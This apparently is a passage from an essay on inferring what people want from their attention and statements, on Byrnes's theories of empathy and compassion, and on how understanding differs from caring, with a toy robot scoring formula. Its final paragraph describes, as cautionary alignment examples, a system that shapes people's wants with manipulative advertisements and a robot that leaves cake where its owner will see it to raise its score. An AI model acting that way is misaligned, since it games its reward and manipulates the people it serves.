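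One could also assume that people look at things exactly as carefully as is worthwhile for them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) shows that, under this assumption, an observer who watches someone in several environments can narrow down what that person wants to a set of possibilities, but not to a single answer.

Asking her would often be the best way to choose among those possibilities. Her answers are behaviour too, so a machine still has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's statements about their values can change with the order of the questions. Still, she can say "I'd love some, but don't let me" in a few seconds, and that would be clearer than any record of her eye movements.

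### Does attention mark thoughts about other people?

Byrnes once proposed a different role for attention. He wants to know how the brain makes people care about one another, because developers might be able to use a similar mechanism in AI. He divides the brain into a part that learns about the world and a part that contains innate drives. The innate part has to react differently to a person's own anger than to someone else's, but he couldn't see how it would tell them apart.

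*Spatial attention as a "tell" for empathetic simulation?* (April 2024) suggests that the brain uses the location of attention to identify whose feeling it is representing. Suppose Zoe is shouting at a man, and for a fraction of a second he imagines how angry she feels. His attention is then on her body, whereas it is on his own body when he thinks about his own anger. The innate part of his brain tracks where his attention is, so it could distinguish her anger from his. A second signal, which marks the presence of a person, would help to separate how Zoe feels from how he feels about her.

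In September 2024 Byrnes added a note withdrawing the main claim. He still thought that the brain tracks the location of attention, but no longer that it uses the location to recognise thoughts about other people's feelings. If the claim had been right, attention would have played a direct part in how people respond to one another's feelings. That wouldn't have shown that gaze does too, because people can attend to somebody without looking at them.

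Byrnes published a replacement that November, and still defended it in a May 2026 version. In the new theory, seeing or thinking about another person briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily feelings. Any feeling that the learning part of the brain represents at that moment is probably the other person's, so the innate part can treat it that way. The result is compassion if the brain has classed the other person as a friend, and spite if it has classed them as an enemy. Byrnes calls his account of compassion and spite speculative, and it needs experimental tests.

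The theory implies that only what other people seem to feel directly triggers these innate reactions, not what they see or think. If so, knowing that a woman is looking at a kettle wouldn't by itself make anyone want to help her. An observer would first have to connect the look with a feeling, such as her worry that she left it on.

### Knowing what someone wants and caring about it

Understanding what someone wants doesn't require caring about them. A con artist, for example, may understand his victim's wishes better than her friends do. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes argues that perceiving someone's suffering can produce sympathy if the person is a friend and pleasure if the person is an enemy. Sympathy can also make people look away, because watching a friend suffer is unpleasant. And people can care about someone without knowing what that person wants, as when they give others what they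 would like themselves.

Psychologists also think the motive to help needs its own explanation. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Dan Batson attributes it to empathic concern, a feeling such as sympathy or tenderness for someone in need. A study reported by USC Dornsife found that participants came to care more about someone whose happiness had been linked to rewards for the participants, and that this lasted after the rewards stopped. So people may learn to care partly by being rewarded when others are happy, not only by understanding others better.

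Some researchers think that caring might come without special effort. Beren Millidge has argued that empathy follows naturally from how brains learn what is rewarding, because someone else's pain resembles one's own. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to feel differently about things that are alike in some ways, such as tofu and feta. His reply seems persuasive for machines, since an AI system can learn to predict pain without having felt any.

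Neither gaze following nor intention reading supplies a motive to help. Tomasello's motive to share comes closer, but a child who wants someone to look at a toy with her doesn't necessarily want to help them. In a machine, the motive has to come from its training or design. Suppose a robot chooses whichever action has the highest score:

score = w × R̂

R̂ is the robot's estimate of how much its owner wants the result, and w is how much her wants count in its decisions. If w is zero, the robot may understand her perfectly and still do nothing for her. If w is negative, understanding her better makes it more harmful. A robot with a positive w that has inferred the opposite of her preferences will behave exactly like one with a negative w that has inferred them correctly, but better inference can fix only the robot with the positive w.

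Even a robot with a positive w and a good estimate of her preferences might do harm if it could change what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. A robot that scored well whenever its owner got what she had been looking at could similarly leave a cake on the worktop where she was bound to see it.
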